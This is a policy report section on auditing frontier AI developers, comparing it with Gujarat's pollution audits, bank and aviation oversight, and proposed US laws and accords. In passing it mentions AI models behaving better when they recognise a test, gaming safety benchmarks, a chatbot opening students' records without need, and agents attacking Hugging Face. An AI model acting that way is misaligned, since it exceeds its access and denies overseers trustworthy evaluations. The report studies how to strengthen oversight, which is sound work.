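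## Proposals for outside verification and how auditing has worked elsewhere

People who want stronger checks on frontier developers than METR can provide often point to industries that use outside auditors. In many of those industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. An experiment in India measured how badly that arrangement can work and how much a regulator can improve it.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

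The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of many of its dirtier factories since 1996. At first, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its air and water pollution on three visits a year and reported to the state regulator. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report.

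In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost around 40,000. The low price suggests that auditors often skipped measurements and made up the results.

The researchers and the regulator tried a different system on a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within about two weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings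 were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut this rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the rules and not from a better choice of firms.

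Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, gives the drop as 28%. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit. In 2015, Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state.

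Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which one mattered most. They argue each depends on the others. If nobody repeated the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor who was paid a higher fee. Repeat readings would help less if plants could still pick an auditor known to be lenient, and random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

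The experiment is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires, pays and checks them. Applying it to AI is harder, mainly because nobody has an instrument that measures the risk of catastrophe from an AI model, whereas a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment. Plants also knew the date of an audit in advance and could run their filters harder that day, much as a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. An unannounced visit can catch a plant doing this, but a model may recognise a test even without warning.

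Repeat checks and random assignment also work less well when there are few developers and auditors. If an auditor falsified one reading at each of ten plants, and each reading had a 20% chance of being repeated, the chance of at least one repeat would be 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%. An auditor who made one false finding about one AI developer would face only a 20% chance. Random assignment needs a pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study, whereas only a few organisations can assess a frontier model. A government could still pay these organisations from a central fund and have another team repeat part of every audit.

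### Bank examiners and aircraft certification

Bank examiners do not always use their legal powers in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The US Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. Examiners at least had measures of capital and cash, and rules written after earlier bank failures. The authorities could take over the bank and sell it. No one has comparable measures for frontier AI, and no authority can take back a model once people have downloaded copies.

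The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some employees of aircraft makers do certification work on its behalf, and Boeing employees did this for the 737 MAX. The plane's flight-control software could push the nose down on the reading of a single faulty sensor, and two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. A congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some of the employees acting for the agency had not passed on safety concerns. A frontier developer that audits itself would have the same conflict of interest.

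Aircraft are nevertheless easier to certify than AI models. The regulator compares a fixed design with detailed written requirements, while a developer may change a model or its safeguards after release. Investigators can also recover flight recorders after a crash. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026), written by August, an AI auditor describes a university chatbot that began opening students' personal records without needing them. The engineers fixed the fault but kept no record of the incident, because no rule required one. August wants audits of developers' test environments as well as released products, registration of frontier models, and legal deadlines for reporting incidents.

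Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, also cites finance and aviation as industries where outside assessment has shown its limits. She thinks testers can find faults but need other tools to change what companies do, including measurement standards and a duty for companies to fix those faults (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*).

### The frontier AI auditing proposal

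*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for AI auditors. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI.

The auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do damage while only its developer's staff are using it. They could see the model's internals, how the company trained it and divides its computing power, and records of who made safety decisions, and they could interview staff. Anthropic dropped METR's check on computing power, but if audits normally required access to that information, readers could see that an audit without it was incomplete.

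For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could read documents at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise data that the auditors are not allowed to see. The company would publish a summary or redacted report and give the full report to its board and, in some cases, to a regulator.

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to tell readers how far to rely on an audit:

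| Level | What it involves | When companies could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, which still relies heavily on what the company provides | Now, as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole company | Soon, for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | After more technical research |
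| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | After more technical research |

Labels like these would help because outside reviews of AI companies vary widely. For example, METR had very different access for its two autumn reviews of Anthropic, and a reader who sees only "independently reviewed" cannot tell them apart. But even the second level, the near-term goal, would not rule out a company deceiving its auditors.

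Audit findings would also come with conditions and lapse when those no longer held. For example, a finding that a model is safe because it is weak would lapse once the company trained a stronger one. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents.

To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would make them disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, in either direction. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a friendly auditor. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Duflo and colleagues cite an example from credit ratings, a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from one paid by investors.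 The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Someone also has to check the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body like the one the US created for company auditors in 2002, which decides who may perform audits, investigates auditors and fines them. Such a body would partly serve the same purpose as the repeat visits in Gujarat. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of a more radical measure, making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it in the 2002 law.

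Some of the proposal's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which would probably get more work if audits became standard. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but an accreditation scheme designed by existing evaluators could favour their methods and keep newcomers out.

### How deeply evaluators can test a model

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide the access an auditor needs to test a model into access to the model itself, information about it, and time. They note that Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The longest tests they consider last more than 20 working days.

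| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask questions and read the answers | Little | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| 2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | A substantial amount | A large gain in ability |
| 3 | Examine all its internals and retrain it | Nearly everything relevant | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

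Deeper access mainly reduces the chance of missing a dangerous ability. An evaluator who can retrain the model can find out whether an ability is absent or only hidden by the model's refusals. More time also helps evaluators avoid false alarms, since they can repeat a test with a surprising result before they report it.

Each further level of access increases the developer's security risk and takes more staff time. Some researchers have worked out details of a model's design from the probabilities it returned, and an evaluator who works for several developers could accidentally pass ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies such as temporary accounts, logs of everything an evaluator does, and tools that let an evaluator run an analysis without taking a copy of the model. Some of these tools are still too slow or awkward for routine use on the largest models.

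Testing does not replace the company-wide audit that Brundage and colleagues propose, because even an evaluator with full access to a model could not tell from the model alone that the developer had ignored a failed test.

### Laws, accords and a standards body

Governments and companies have set up or proposed several schemes, which differ in who does the checking and what happens if the result is bad.

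| Scheme | Who chooses the checker | What the checker may see | What becomes public | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No outside auditor required; the state checks | Companies' safety documents and incident reports | Companies' frameworks and reports, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million for breaking the company's own framework |
| EU code of practice | The company | "Appropriate" access to models and information | Summaries, where necessary | Possible fines for breaching the EU's AI Act |
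| US government testing | The government tests | Models before release, often with fewer safeguards | What the government decides | No fixed consequence |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | The company, from licensed organisations in the top tier | Unredacted records, staff and systems | A redacted report on the yearly compliance audit | Fines, or suspension in an emergency |
| White House accord | The company | Its internal controls | No set rule | No set penalty |
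| Industry standards body (under discussion) | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

California's law relies on developers to design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law is meant to produce evidence for later rules, since a government may choose bad rules if it acts too early, or act too late if it waits. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Singer and colleagues say California still needs to make sure that companies report enough about serious incidents and to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Without that capacity, the state would have to take much of what developers tell it on trust.

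Companies can voluntarily follow the EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The code says external evaluators should get "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". Charnock and colleagues read these phrases as matching their three levels, but a developer could argue that answering questions for a few days is best practice because that is what evaluators usually get.

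Government testers can avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company hires its own auditor. CAISI, the US centre that tested DeepSeek's models, made agreements in May 2026 with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards, so it can test abilities that are blocked for ordinary customers.

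Governments can also act on safety concerns without a settled procedure. In June, the US effectively took Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 off the market through export controls until Anthropic had strengthened their security, according to Fortune (2026). In August, the White House reviewed a voluntary evaluation framework with developers but would not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy may protect details of dangerous tests, but outsiders cannot judge whether an unpublished framework is strict.

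The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set up much more formal checks. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four other members on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

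The bill would require a yearly audit of any frontier developer that has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. The developer would choose and pay the auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the payment could not depend on the result. The developer would have to publish a redacted version of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

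The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier. The verifier would judge whether their safety measures were adequate, which is harder than checking whether they kept their promises. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. Each report would have to describe any important limits on the verifier's access, so the government would know if a developer restricted that access.

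A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended a proper fix. This rule would reward verifiers for reporting problems, unlike Gujarat's old system, which rewarded auditors for being lenient. But the penalty would usually come only after the weakness had become apparent, whereas half of the repeat visits in Gujarat took place within ten days of the audit.

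A verifier that thought a catastrophe was imminent would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal possible after a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million per violation per day.

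In return, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. The sponsors' summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive endorsed the plan. OpenAI may want stronger checks, but a developer also has an interest in facing one national law instead of several state ones.

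On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, work with an independent outside auditor, and have a board committee at each company review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

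The companies later set deadlines: each is to hire an auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check against, and the company will write those standards itself. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

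An industry body could set a shared standard. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under government supervision. Rubio-Licht reported that by mid-September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body to test advanced models before release. The companies have much of the expertise such a body would need, but they would benefit from easy tests or from tests only large companies could afford. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers test each other's models. Rivals would have good reason to look for faults, but equally good reason to exaggerate them or learn from the design.

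### Whether auditing is premature

Cotra (2026), who works in the field at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. An auditor needs a claim precise enough to be false and a reliable way to test it, and Cotra thinks both are missing for the risk of losing control of AI. Companies make vague claims about this risk, and none has published claims that cover all the important questions. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. A model may score well on a safety benchmark only because its training taught it to do well on that benchmark.

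Cotra proposes that outside investigators focus on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competing companies could then copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately for legal and social reasons. Scientists without a stake in fast development could help set standards. Readers could also tell a careful evaluator from a friendly one by seeing how each reached its conclusions. METR followed this approach when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It published its methods and much of the evidence, though not its prompts or code.

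The objection is strongest against the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. The bill defines adequate safety measures as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply this definition, a verifier would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened and weigh it against benefits such as new medicines. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree. Verifiers would also propose their own methods when applying for a licence, so a developer might look for the one whose methods were most favourable to it.

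But some claims can be checked now. Suppose a developer promises to turn off a model's safeguards and give it 50 attempts at each dangerous task. An auditor can read the test logs and count the attempts. Whether 50 is enough would remain a scientific question, but the public would at least learn whether the tests took place. However, these audits are only as useful as the promises they cover. If a company promised only to consider a pause, an auditor could confirm that it had kept its promise even if it decided not to pause.

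Brundage and colleagues had argued eight months earlier that transparency alone cannot earn well-founded trust, because companies have legitimate reasons to keep many safety details private and most readers could not interpret them anyway. METR's November assessment of Anthropic partly supports both views. Its researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, as Cotra would expect in a young science. But because Anthropic redacted material, publishing first would not have worked there unless the rules on what companies must disclose had changed.

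Cotra thinks outside verification is valuable in principle. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to do first and what to call it. An investigation that finds new facts is useful even without a standard, but customers may trust it more than they should if it is called an "audit". One test would be to give two teams the same private records and ask each for a verdict. If they usually agreed, the methods might be settled enough for audits, although both teams could still be making the same mistake. A single team's approval would mean little if the two often disagreed.

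Waiting also has a drawback, because outsiders without access to test environments depend on developers to tell them about near misses and may never see the evidence that Cotra wants. Legislators could require access and incident reports now and postpone formal verdicts on overall safety until evaluators have better methods.

### Cost, leaks, expertise and capture

Money is probably the smallest obstacle. If an audit took 50 people, each costing $500,000 a year, it would cost $25 million a year. A developer that just reached the FRONTIER Act's top tier would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI, so the audit would add less than 1%. Smaller developers would find it harder to pay, which is a good reason to apply the strictest rules only to the largest.

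There may not be enough people to do the work. If each of the accord's six companies wanted as many embedded evaluators as METR has at Anthropic, together they would need 36 people who understand frontier models, security and company records. The White House published the deadline for hiring auditors only four weeks in advance. Some companies may turn to general accounting or consulting firms, which know how to check internal controls but may not recognise a badly designed test of a model. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors hire specialists for parts of a job, as would the FRONTIER Act if the licensed verifier remained responsible for the result.

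More auditors with deeper access would also give thieves more people to target. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the most sensitive files on their own premises and giving each auditor only what the task requires. However, these precautions slow the work, and a developer could use them to obstruct an unwelcome investigation unless the verifier had to report limits on its access, as under the FRONTIER Act.

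The industry may also capture its auditors without paying them, because the people who write the rules, check compliance and build the models often come from the same small group. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. Such moves are legal and can spread useful knowledge. A waiting period would give auditors less reason to go easy on a possible employer, though it might also deter badly needed experts. Repeat checks by a second team, as in Gujarat, would make leniency riskier without stopping anyone from changing jobs.
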